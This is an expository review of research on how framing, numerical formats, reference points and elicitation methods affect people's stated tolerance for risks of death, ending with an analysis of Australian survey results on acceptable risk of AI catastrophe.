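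One possible reason for these effects is that people don't add up a repeated risk themselves. *Probability or time effect of presentation format on continuous risky decisions* suggests that when a continuing risk is presented as a probability, people may ignore how it accumulates and so underestimate it.

People may also dismiss a very small risk. Slovic and his co-authors describe a farm management game in which players could insure against five hazards. The average loss from each was $495 and the premium was always $500. For a hazard with a 25% chance of costing $1,980, 73% of players bought insurance. Only 33% did for one with a 0.2% chance of costing $247,500, enough to lose them the farm. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a meta-analysis, cites research suggesting that people often confuse low probabilities with zero. Describing a risk over a longer period could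 therefore change people's answers by making the probability large enough to take seriously. In laboratory experiments, Slovic and colleagues got people to insure against rare threats by having them consider a longer period.

Extinction might not follow this pattern. Slovic and his co-authors pointed out that many people reacted strongly to the prospect of a nuclear reactor accident, and attributed this to critics' belief that such an accident was quite likely. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, which reviews experiments on emotion and risk, suggests another explanation, that people may dread an outcome so much that even large differences in probability hardly affect their reaction. People who think about extinction in this way would find 1 in 10,000 a year alarming from the start, and changing the period might make little difference.

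### Large numerators and "1 in X"

The numbers used to express a probability can make it seem larger or smaller. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second death rate is nearly twice the first. People seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group, a tendency psychologists call *denominator neglect*.

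The same thing happens when people can win by drawing a red jelly bean from either of two trays. They tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans out of 100 to one with 3 out of 10, although the chance of winning is the same. Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number*, found a related effect during the pandemic. People perceived a higher risk from COVID-19 when they saw the total number of cases than when they saw a frequency with a relatively small denominator. These results suggest that "800,000 expected deaths" would alarm people more than "1 in 10,000".

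People tend to think an event is more likely when its probability is given as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100". Psychologists call this the *1-in-X effect*. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of expressing the same risk. Compared with a percentage, "x in 100" raised perceived risk by 11 percentage points, "x in 1000" by 13 and "1 in x" by 30. The effect also appears outside health. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 76.5% of people called a growth rate high or very high when it was in the 1-in-X format, against 54.1% for the equivalent percentage.

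Other experiments have found smaller effects. Sirota and Juanchich (2019), in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, ran three experiments with 1,912 people in the UK. In the first, participants imagined booking a trip to Kenya and learning that their risk of malaria was either "1 in 13" or "10 in 130". On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated the probability at 6.3 on average in the first format and 5.2 in the second. The other two experiments were about prednisolone, a steroid that can cause depression or hallucinations. The National Health Service's website gave the risk as 1 in 20, but the drug's leaflet gave it as 5 in 100. Participants in the second experiment rated the probability at 5.1 with the website's wording and 3.8 with the leaflet's.

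The third experiment compared "1 in 20" with "10 in 200", and the ratings were 5.2 and 4.9, a difference that could be due to chance. This failure to find a clear effect is notable because the 702 participants roughly matched the UK adult population, whereas the first two experiments used volunteers from an online panel who were mostly women and fairly young. Across all three experiments, the 1-in-X format raised perceived probability by 0.36 standard deviations. Sirota and Juanchich note that this is similar to the result of an earlier meta-analysis, *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014), which included some studies with no effect.

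Researchers don't know when the numerator effect will outweigh the 1-in-X effect. A review by Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, gives "1 in 20" and "10 in 200" as an example in which people see the larger numerator as riskier. But Sirota and Juanchich's third experiment used the same ratios and found a small difference in the opposite direction. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, point out that people usually see both ratios together in the jelly-bean task, whereas experiments on the 1-in-X effect show them one at a time. This may partly explain the conflicting results. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether a 1% risk of extinction would seem worse as "1 in 100" or as "80 million in 8 billion".

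The cause of the 1-in-X effect is also unclear. One idea is that people can easily imagine the "one" as a particular person, perhaps themselves. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, tested several explanations in a series of small experiments. Participants found it easier to visualise 1-in-X ratios and to think of examples, but they were no quicker to do so. The effect was about the same for COVID-19 as for the much less familiar anaplasma infection.

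These experiments mostly used probabilities far above 1 in 10,000. The lowest probability in Freeman and colleagues' comparison of formats was 0.1%, where the researchers saw signs that the differences might shrink.

Very small probabilities are also hard to report when people have to give a number themselves. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, participants read about medicines and estimated their own chance of side effects. For two of the medicines, the stated probabilities were 0.1% and 0.01%, but participants could answer only in whole percentages. The smallest answer above zero, 1%, was ten times the first probability and a hundred times the second. A survey about AI with the same response format would force someone who tolerates a 1 in 10,000 risk to answer either 0% or at least 1%. The choice between percentages and odds also affects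 the public's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

Asking for an answer in the form "1 in X" solves that problem but creates another, because a person who wants to allow less risk has to write a larger number. Schneider and colleagues warn that some readers think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is greater than 500. Respondents who make this mistake could state a looser limit when they mean a stricter one.

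### From perceived risk to decisions

A wording that makes a risk seem larger should make people less willing to accept it. Sirota and Juanchich tested this by asking participants whether they would cancel the trip to Kenya or refuse the steroid.

Pighin and colleagues gave each participant £1 in real money, and the participant could either give up a few pence for certain or take a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Some read that the chance was "1 in 20" and others that it was "5 in 100". Taking the chance cost 5p on average. The certain loss was also 5p in six samples, but it was 6p or 7p in two others, which made the gamble the better deal.

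| Decision | Accepted the risk as "1 in X" | Accepted it with larger numbers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirota and Juanchich: travel to Kenya | 61% | 69% | 8 |
| Sirota and Juanchich: take the steroid, second experiment | 47% | 59% | 12 |
| Sirota and Juanchich: take the steroid, third experiment | 42% | 43% | 1 |
| Pighin and colleagues: gamble or lose 5p, six samples combined | 49% | 65% | 16 |
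| Pighin and colleagues: gamble or lose 6p | 55% | 73% | 18 |
| Pighin and colleagues: gamble or lose 7p | 74% | 70% | −4 |

People mostly accepted less risk in the 1-in-X format, but the results varied. In the six samples with a sure loss of 5p, the gap between formats ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points and was statistically significant in only three. Sirota and Juanchich report that across their experiments the 1-in-X format led to 12 more cautious decisions per 100 people, but the percentages they give for each experiment imply about 7.

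When the certain loss was 7p, the format no longer made a clear difference. This was a single experiment with 129 people but, as with the casino bets, small influences seem to matter most when people like two options about equally.

Perceived risk and decisions don't always change together. In Sirota and Juanchich's first two experiments, the difference in perceived probability accounted for the whole effect on decisions. But *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* found that presentation changed how risky hormone treatment for breast cancer seemed to women without significantly affecting their hypothetical treatment decisions. When Pighin and colleagues added a picture of all the lottery tickets, the format had no clear effect on how likely people thought they were to lose. Yet in a separate sample that saw the same picture, 47% gambled when the chance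 was written as "1 in 20" and 68% when it was written as "5 in 100".

A study that finds a change in perceived risk doesn't necessarily show a change in tolerance. The seat-belt experiment came closer to measuring tolerance because participants answered a question about a law, but the advice they received makes the result hard to interpret.

The participants also chose whether to accept a given risk rather than naming a limit. If "1 in 100" makes people more uneasy than "1%", they would plausibly name a lower limit when asked to answer in the form "1 in X", but these experiments did not test that prediction.

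### Judging a chemical plant

All these effects are easier to understand if people have little sense of what a small probability means. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) studied this in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* by telling people about the risk of a serious accident at a chemical plant. The risk of death was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, so the riskiest plant was a hundred times as dangerous as the safest. The researchers also gave comparisons with other risks, such as fatal car accidents, to see whether people could then judge how safe each plant was.

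They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between such low probabilities, in particular comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale that evoke their own feelings of risk. For example, many drivers know how much more nervous they feel on an icy mountain road than on a dry motorway. If they also know the probability of a fatal accident on each, they can judge whether living near the plant is more like one or the other.

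Kunreuther and colleagues explained their results with *evaluability*, an idea from the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his co-workers. A feature is hard to evaluate when people don't know which values are high or low, and they then give it little weight. In Hsee's best-known example, people said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the new-looking one offered more, because people could tell that a torn cover was bad but not whether 10,000 entries was few. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

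Most people who see a fatality risk of 1 in a million on its own can tell only that it is small, and the same is true of 1 in 10 million. Their reaction depends on things they can evaluate, such as how frightening a chemical accident would be or how large the numbers on the page look. This would explain why a hundredfold difference in risk can have little effect on people, while rewording "5 in 100" as "1 in 20", which is the same risk, has a noticeable one.

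Freeman and colleagues found no effect of number format when they also described another person's risk for comparison, so comparisons may reduce the effects of wording. But a comparison is itself a cue, and the result may depend on which one the researcher picks.

The imagined extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year shows how much the choice could matter. By Slovic and colleagues' figures, 800 car trips a year carried a risk of a fatal accident of about 1 in 4,400, more than twice the extinction risk. Compared with that, the risk from AI looks like one people already accept every year. But the US aviation standard for critical failures is one in a billion per flight-hour. Spread evenly over the 8,766 hours in a year, the extinction risk is about 11 in a billion per hour, eleven times that limit.

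Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but they leave out that a car accident or plane crash kills a limited number of people, while extinction kills everyone. Survey respondents shown only the driving figure could see the risk from AI as ordinary, while those shown only the aviation standard could see the same risk as far too high.

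## Surveys and valuation studies of tolerable risk before AI

Comparisons with driving or flying are persuasive because people already live with those risks. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to build a method on this. He reasoned that if a society has put up with a risk for decades, people must find it acceptable, so accident statistics should show how much risk they will bear for a given benefit. Psychologists responded by asking people how much safer each technology should be. Economists asked what people would pay for a lower chance of death, and medical researchers asked patients what chance of death they would accept for a better treatment. All of them studied hazards far more familiar than AI, yet their results also depended on how the researcher set up the question.

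### Reading tolerance from accident records

Starr's method assumes that society has found a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Starr compared the death rates of several activities with their estimated benefits in dollars. Acceptable risk seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, they seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives. They also seemed to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

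Otway and Cohen (1975) worried in *Revealed Preferences* that readers had begun to treat these patterns as laws of human behaviour, despite Starr's caveats. They repeated the analysis with the same data.

Starr based the cube rule partly on a comparison of miners' wages with their accident rates, counting the whole wage as the benefit of taking the risk. Otway and Cohen pointed out that a miner would earn something even for perfectly safe work. When they subtracted this basic wage, which they put at about $2.00 an hour, the cubic relationship became roughly linear.

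An invented example shows why the subtraction matters so much. Suppose safe work pays $2.00 an hour, one mine pays $2.50, and another mine, twice as dangerous, pays $3.00. The extra pay for danger doubles from 50 cents to $1.00, in proportion to the risk. But the total wage rises by only 20%, so if it is used as the measure of benefit, risk appears to grow with nearly the fourth power of benefit, because 1.2^3.8 ≈ 2.

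Starr's other source was a chart of risks and benefits for voluntary and involuntary activities. Otway and Cohen fitted a curve to the voluntary activities and found that risk rose in proportion to benefit raised to the power of 1.8. For the involuntary activities, they found a power of about 6 after dropping natural hazards, which had no recorded benefit and which Starr had placed on the chart arbitrarily. If the benefit rises tenfold, the acceptable risk rises about 63-fold under a power of 1.8, a thousandfold under Starr's cube rule and a millionfold under a power of 6.

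The two fitted curves also cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on the size of the benefit. At some levels of benefit, people would appear to accept more risk from involuntary activities than from voluntary ones. Otway and Cohen still thought personal control affects how much risk people accept, but they considered any fixed ratio speculative.

The position of each point on the chart was also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen instead used the utility industry's output and got about $100. They did not claim either figure was right, but under the cube rule, a tenfold lower benefit makes the acceptable risk of generating electricity a thousand times lower.

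Otway and Cohen's own curves are no better a guide to what society accepts. Three points remained on the involuntary curve (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power), and moving any of them would change its shape. Otway and Cohen acknowledged this and fitted the curves only to test the cube rule.

The risk from disease is also a poor yardstick for acceptable risk. Starr saw that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, until almost everyone did and the risk had levelled off near that of disease. But disposable income grew about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, so more people may have driven because they could afford a car.

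Even perfect data would not show whether people accept the risks they bear. Death rates do not record what people believed about a danger when they exposed themselves to it. Fischhoff contrasts a middle-aged factory worker who lives beside the plant for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move away when the plant arrived. Both face the same risk, but only the worker chose it. Historical records avoid the problem of question wording, but the result still depends on what analysts count as a benefit and which activities they put on the chart.

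### How much safer should it be?

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept. They surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, swimming and vaccinations.

For each item, participants said whether the present risk was acceptable, whether the item could be riskier, or whether it was too risky. In the last two cases, they wrote how many times riskier or safer it should be, rather than an acceptable probability of death. The instructions defined an acceptable level as the point at which more safety would no longer be worth its cost, not as an ideal level. The researchers also collected ratings of each item's present risk and benefits. If people rated an item's present risk at 200 and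 wanted it to be ten times safer, its acceptable risk was 20.

Participants generally thought that present risks were too high, which is a problem for Starr's method because it depends on those risks being about right. Across the 30 items, people saw little connection between an activity's present risk and its benefits. The connection appeared only when the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels that participants called acceptable, which were higher for more beneficial activities. The survey therefore supported Starr's view that people will bear more risk for more benefit, but contradicted the claim that they already do so in the right proportion.

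The researchers also asked about nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people took it voluntarily and whether scientists understood it. Participants' answers fell largely along two dimensions, which helped predict how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. According to Slovic and colleagues, this and later surveys showed that voluntariness was only one influence, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe. Dread was the most important factor in later work. The more dread a hazard evoked, the more people wanted to reduce its risk and the stricter they wanted regulation to be.

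That finding makes it harder to treat acceptable risk as a number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues discussed proposals to give an accident that kills *N* people a weight of *N*^α, with α greater than 1. If α is 2, one accident with 100 deaths weighs as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each. They doubted that any such formula could work, citing the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. People seem to have taken it as a warning of worse to come. Someone might refuse a small risk of an AI accident for the same reason, even if it would kill very few people.

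When the researchers asked other groups to rank the 30 items by risk, students put nuclear power first, as the League's members had, but members of a businesspeople's club put it eighth. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. Slovic and colleagues describe a later analysis of individual answers, which found that some people saw certain activities as both risky and highly beneficial, while others thought that whatever was beneficial was also safe. The second group may never have seen a trade-off between risk and benefit.

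The response format in the 1978 survey also influenced the answers. "How many times safer?" asks for an adjustment relative to the present risk. A person who overestimates the present danger of nuclear power may ask for a thousandfold improvement and still end up with a laxer limit than someone who asks for a tenfold improvement from a more accurate starting point. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, report experiments in which people could reliably tell which of two causes of death was more common only when it was more than twice as common. "Twice as safe" is therefore about as fine a distinction as many people can draw. People also tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones.

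The format also works only if people can name a satisfactory level without seeing any alternative. The instructions mentioned the cost of more safety, but participants saw neither prices nor a list of safer designs. A participant who wanted cars to be five times safer might have changed their answer after learning that this would require a national speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Cole and Withey thought it premature to specify any threshold of socially acceptable risk, because nobody yet knew how much weight people gave to risk when judging a proposed activity.

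### Paying for a smaller chance of death

Economists brought in cost through *contingent valuation*, which uses surveys to ask what people would pay for something they cannot ordinarily buy, such as cleaner air in their city. If the benefit is a lower chance of death, the answers show how much people will pay for safety, and so how much risk they should accept for a given gain.

For small changes in risk, the theory makes a clear prediction. Suppose a person with wealth *w* has a chance *p* of dying this year, and can pay *v* to reduce it by a small amount *r*. Let *u*(*w*) be the value of being alive with that wealth, and give death a value of zero. The most the person should pay satisfies

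(1 − *p*)*u*(*w*) = (1 − *p* + *r*)*u*(*w* − *v*).

When *r* is small, this gives approximately

*v* ≈ *r* × *u*(*w*) / [(1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*)],

where *u*′(*w*) is the value of an extra dollar. Everything after *r* is the same for any small reduction, so a person should pay almost twice as much for a reduction of 2 in 10,000 as for one of 1 in 10,000.

People often say they would pay about the same for a large reduction in risk as for a small one. This is an example of *scope insensitivity*, in which answers barely change when the size of the risk or benefit changes greatly. In 1999 James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed contingent valuation studies of health risks and found that most could not test properly for the problem. They also repeated a recent survey whose results had looked plausible, and found that people's answers could be seriously insensitive to probability. A survey can therefore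 produce a reasonable average price for safety even if respondents paid little attention to how much safety they were buying.

The consequences for acceptable risk are large. Suppose people would pay $200 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and also $200 to reduce it by 10 in 10,000. The first answer implies that preventing one expected death is worth $2 million, the total that 10,000 people would pay. The second implies $200,000. If a new technology would give each person a benefit worth $20, they should accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 100,000 on the first figure and 1 in 10,000 on the second. The limit changes tenfold because the researcher asked about a different risk reduction.

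Careful surveys reduce this problem but do not always remove it. In Hamilton, Ontario, 930 people aged 40 to 75 completed a computer survey with visual and audio aids to help them understand the risks. Their average offers implied a value of about C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million per death prevented. The higher value came from the smaller risk reduction, because people offered only about 1.6 times as much for a reduction five times as large.

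Defenders of contingent valuation argue that critics have relied too much on badly designed surveys. The best-known example of scope insensitivity comes from an early 1990s survey about preventing migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. People offered an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The economist Richard Carson objected that the interviewers had recruited people in shopping malls, and that the survey had also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared about the species rather than individual birds could reasonably have seen little difference. In 1997 Carson reviewed more than 30 studies that asked different groups to value different amounts of the same good, and found that in most of them people offered significantly more for the larger amount.

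Carson's review is good evidence that people do not ignore scope altogether. But a survey passes this kind of test if people pay detectably more for a larger amount, and the Hamilton survey shows that the increase can still be far smaller than the theory predicts. For birds or wilderness, a small increase need not be a mistake, because people may care less about each additional bird. That defence is much weaker for small changes in one's own risk of death, because even a reduction of 5 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 10,000, is far too small to satisfy anyone's interest in staying alive.

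Some respondents may also have priced something other than what the survey described. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick point out in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* that people who misunderstand or distrust an offer may evaluate a different one. Sceptical people who are told that a pill will reduce their risk of death by 5 in 10,000 might assume that the true figure is closer to 2 in 10,000 and price that instead. Their values could be stable even though their answers look insensitive. The survey would still give the wrong price, because the researcher would divide their offers by 5 instead of 2.

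Stated prices can also be hard to interpret when people cannot do without the thing they are pricing. Cole and Withey questioned what it means to ask individuals how much they would pay for electricity or car travel in a society built around both. People have few alternatives in the short run, so the question contains an element of coercion. Questions about the benefits of AI could have the same problem once schools, hospitals and employers depend on it.

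### One more injury in 10,000

Willingness to pay measures what people will give up to reduce a risk. But a new technology usually increases some risk, and people react very differently to increases than to reductions.

In 1987 Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber showed people a can of a fictitious insecticide that cost $10. For every 10,000 cans sold, it caused 15 poisonings from inhalation and 15 from skin contact. People in households without young children would pay an average of $3.78 extra to eliminate both risks, or about 25 cents for each reduction of one case of both kinds. The researchers then asked how much cheaper the can would have to be for people to accept 16 cases of each kind instead of 15. At the same rate, a discount of 25 cents should have been enough, but 77% refused to buy the riskier can at any price.

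It is hard to believe that most people set no limit on the value of avoiding a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning, since the same people would pay only a few dollars to avoid a risk 15 times as large. One explanation is that they took the existing 15 cases as their reference point and counted the sixteenth as a loss. In prospect theory, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. If there had always been 16 cases, they might have paid only 25 cents to reduce the number to 15.

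Some of the refusals could have had other causes. Shoppers may have wondered why a manufacturer would make its product more dangerous, and inferred that the company was careless in other ways. They could also easily refuse the riskier can because other insecticides were available. These reasons make a refusal more sensible, but researchers can learn little from it about what risk of poisoning the person would accept if no other product existed.

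Richard Thaler had described a similar gap in 1980. He asked people how much they would pay for a cure if they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having caught a disease that would kill them painlessly within a week. He also asked how much they would have to be paid to volunteer for research that exposed them to the same chance of catching the disease, with no cure available. Typical answers were $200 and $10,000. Someone who gave both answers would value preventing a death at $200,000 when paying to remove the risk, but at $10 million when being paid to accept it.

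The gap also appears outside disease. In a 2002 review of studies of many goods, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that people asked on average for about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The ratio was larger for goods that people do not normally buy and sell, such as environmental protection. The ratio was no smaller in experiments with real money than in hypothetical ones, so the gap cannot simply come from people answering hypothetical questions carelessly.

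Part of the gap can be rational. People's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the two amounts can differ greatly when a good has no close substitute. Nobody would accept certain death for the amount they could raise to save their own life. But for a small change in the chance of death, the formula above applies almost equally well to paying and to being paid, so wealth cannot easily explain a fiftyfold gap at 1 in 1,000. People may also feel more responsible for a risk they agree to take than for one they already face.

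Real choices also shift with the starting point. *Making Better Decisions*, by Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, describes how drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania chose between two kinds of car insurance, the cheaper of which limited their right to sue for pain and suffering. In New Jersey, where drivers got the cheaper kind unless they asked for the other, 79% kept it. In Pennsylvania, where the default was the full right to sue, 70% kept that. The two states' drivers may have differed in other ways, but an experiment found the same pattern, with 53% choosing the full right to sue when it was the default and 23% when it was not.

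People may keep a default because they take it as a recommendation or don't think a change is worth the trouble, and neither reason is irrational. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that a default changes what people count as a loss. Patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, can have about six months of milder chemotherapy or three months of a more intense kind. The medical facts are the same whichever treatment the doctor presents as standard, but switching from the milder one means finishing sooner but giving up comfort, while switching from the intense one means gaining comfort but losing months of healthy life.

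Surveys about AI risk have no obvious reference point. Researchers could ask how much economic growth people would give up to remove a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI systems that companies are already building, or how much growth they would need in return for allowing companies to create that chance. The insecticide study suggests that many people would give a moderate answer to the first question and refuse the second trade outright. Both questions could accurately describe the same policy choice, depending on whether one treats continued AI development as the status quo.

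### What patients will risk

Patients come closer than most survey respondents to having a definite tolerance for risk. They know what their illness is like, and the researcher can tell them what a treatment would improve, over what period, and what will happen if they refuse it. Many have already had to decide about dangerous treatments. If people can name an acceptable chance of death at all, patients considering a treatment should be able to.

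These studies also avoid putting a price on life. Viscusi, Magat and Huber took an early step in this direction in 1991 by asking people to choose between two places to live that differed in their risks of chronic bronchitis and fatal car accidents. They changed the risks until each person liked both places equally, which let them measure one risk in terms of the other. The median respondent considered a given chance of bronchitis about 32% as bad as the same chance of dying in a car accident.

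Medical researchers now use similar methods to find a patient's *maximum acceptable risk*, the highest chance of death or serious harm that the patient would accept for a specified benefit. In the *threshold technique*, the researcher varies a single risk until the patient changes their mind. For example, a researcher might ask a patient with multiple sclerosis whether they would switch from a safe drug to one that prevents more relapses but can cause a fatal brain infection. If the patient agrees when the chance of infection is 1 in 1,000, and again when it rises to 5 in 1,000, but refuses at 10 in 1,000, their maximum acceptable risk is between 0.5% and 1%. Further questions can narrow this range.

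This is easy to understand, but the first number may act as an anchor. A risk of 1 in 100 may seem very high to a patient who starts at 1 in 1,000, but a great improvement to one who starts at 1 in 10 and works downward. Researchers can test for this by giving patients different starting points. Anchors do affect the prices that people put on medicine. Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people would pay $10 on average to get rid of a migraine. The average was $3.20 when they first considered a price of $1.90, and $17.80 when they first considered $19.

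A *choice experiment* never asks for a limit. Patients see a series of pairs of imaginary medicines that differ in several respects, such as how well they work, how often a patient must take them and how likely they are to kill. Each time, the patient picks one. The researcher then estimates how much each feature contributed to the choices. In a simple version, each medicine has a score

*V* = *b* × (relapses prevented per year) − *c* × (risk of death, in percentage points),

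and the larger the difference between two scores, the more likely patients are to pick the medicine with the higher one. If *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.3, preventing one relapse a year is worth a risk of death of up to 0.6/0.3 = 2%.

Patients never state this number themselves, so they cannot simply adjust it up or down from the first figure they see. But the result depends on the risks the researcher includes. If patients treat every small risk of death as roughly the same, as people often do in valuation surveys, then raising the risk has little effect on their choices and *c* comes out small. If *c* falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the maximum acceptable risk doubles to 4%. Patients who paid too little attention to the size of the risk would therefore appear unusually willing to risk death for their treatment. The calculation also assumes that each additional percentage point matters equally, which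 becomes doubtful when the answer exceeds the highest risk patients saw.

In older medical methods, the choice of technique can greatly change the acceptable risk inferred from a patient's answers. In the *standard gamble*, a patient says how much risk of death they would accept for a chance of perfect health. In the *time trade-off*, the patient says how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. On the simplest theory, someone who considers ten years with an illness as good as eight in perfect health should accept up to a 20% risk of immediate death for a cure, since both answers value life with the illness at 80% of a healthy life. If the same patient accepts only a 5% risk in the standard gamble, that limit is a quarter of the one implied by their time trade-off answer.

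Such a difference need not be an error, since some people dislike gambling with their lives and some care more about the next few years than about distant ones. But the methods should at least agree on which illnesses are worse, and often they do not. Johnson and colleagues report a study of 63 men aged 55 to 75 that compared the time trade-off with a simple rating scale. Only two of the men ranked the health states in exactly the same order with both methods. When the researchers used the men's answers to recommend either surgery or monitoring for prostate cancer, the two methods gave different recommendations for 21% to 52% of them, depending on how severe the researchers assumed the cancer to be.

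Medical training did not prevent this. In an earlier study, 60 physicians answered similar questions about treatments for heart disease, using a rating scale and the standard gamble. For 60% of them, the recommended treatment depended on the method.

Researchers who run choice experiments therefore include questions that test consistency. They might offer one medicine that is better than the other in every respect, repeat an earlier pair, or check that a patient who accepts a 2% risk for a small benefit also accepts it for a larger one. Failing suggests that a patient misunderstood the task or was not paying attention. Passing is less informative, since the students whose social security numbers influenced what they would pay also ranked the products consistently. A better check would be to measure each patient's limit with two methods and compare the results. Some patients always choose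 the medicine with the lower risk of death. They may truly refuse any additional risk, or they may have picked an easy rule to get through a long questionnaire, and researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone.

Regulators have nevertheless found such studies useful. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Maestro system, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals in a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In the main trial, patients with an active device lost 8.5% more of their excess weight than those with an inactive one, short of the trial's target of 10%. In its decision, the FDA also considered a choice experiment it had sponsored, which indicated that some patients with obesity would accept the device's risks for the weight loss they could expect. Guidance it issued the following year lets device makers submit such evidence.

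The FDA had to know only that a substantial group of patients would consider the device worthwhile, because everyone else could decline it. It did not need a precise limit or majority agreement. Even if a different survey method had halved that group, the decision might have been the same. A limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe would not leave that room for disagreement, because people who considered the risk too high could not opt out of it. Fischhoff proposed in 1994 that a technology should count as acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. By that standard, the most cautious people matter most, and they include those who refuse any increase in risk at any price.

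## Surveys about the risk of AI catastrophe

Few surveys have asked people how much risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept. Pollsters more often ask how worried people are about AI, how likely they think a disaster is, or what governments should do. The main exception is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, the Australian survey that Noetel's 4,000-fold safety gap is based on.

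### What Australians would trade for safety

Besides the finding that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, two of the survey's results bear on risk tolerance. Noetel reports that 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Noetel paraphrases the questions and does not list the possible answers, so we can't be sure what people meant. For example, the other half may all have accepted the 1% risk, or some may have been unsure.

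The question about the 1% risk comes closest to measuring a tolerance, because it states both a probability and a benefit. The benefit is very large. Consider someone who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about living as long as possible. If they take the deal, they have a 99% chance of 60 more years. Even if a catastrophe would kill them immediately, they should accept any risk *p* for which

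(1 − *p*) × 60 ≥ 40,

which means any risk up to one in three.

People who refused a 1% risk must therefore have had another reason. They may have been thinking of their children or of the people who would never be born, or they may have objected to gambling with other people's lives at any odds. They may also have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, in which case they rejected a worse deal than the one the survey described. Distrust is a plausible explanation, since only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Unlike people who objected to the gamble itself, those who refused out of distrust might accept the same risk from a developer they trusted.

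The question about a delay instead measures whether people think cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% is worth a ten-year wait. Both options carry a risk, and even a person who would tolerate no more than one in a million should prefer 0.5% to 5%, other things being equal. Support for the delay, at 80%, therefore doesn't show that those respondents considered a 0.5% risk acceptable.

It is less clear how much respondents thought they were giving up. If advanced AI would add 20 years to people's lives, many older people would die during a ten-year delay before they could gain those years. Noetel mentions the extra years only in connection with the 1% risk, and respondents who did not think of them may have thought they would lose little by waiting. The same uncertainty applies to the survey's previous round, in 2024. In *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, which presents those results,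 one of the researchers acknowledged not knowing whether people would have answered differently if the trade-offs had been more salient.

Most respondents in 2025 also supported a 50-year delay. For the same reduction in risk, making the delay five times longer lowered support by less than 30 percentage points. This could be scope insensitivity, with people reacting to the idea of a delay and paying little attention to its length. Or respondents may have considered the length and decided that avoiding a catastrophe is worth even a 50-year delay.

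### One percent and 1 in 30 million

Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high:

0.01 ÷ (1/30,000,000) = 300,000.

Although 94% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying, only half refused a 1% risk, which seems strange. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% wanted that level of safety but did not refuse the 1% risk (94% + 50% − 100%).

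However, one figure is a person's risk of dying on a single flight, and the other is the risk of a catastrophe for the whole world, presumably over many years. Counting repeated flights narrows the difference but does not remove it. A person would have to take about 300,000 flights to face a 1% risk of death, which would take more than 800 years at one flight a day.

The answers are easier to reconcile if people were thinking of different kinds of AI. When they said "AI systems" should be as safe as aircraft, they may have had in mind products such as a self-driving car or a program that reads X-rays. Someone can hold each product to that standard and still accept a 1% risk from a project that would end climate change.

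The benefits differ too. Noetel describes the aviation standard without mentioning any benefit from AI, whereas the 1% risk came with two enormous benefits. Benefits that large could justify accepting more risk.

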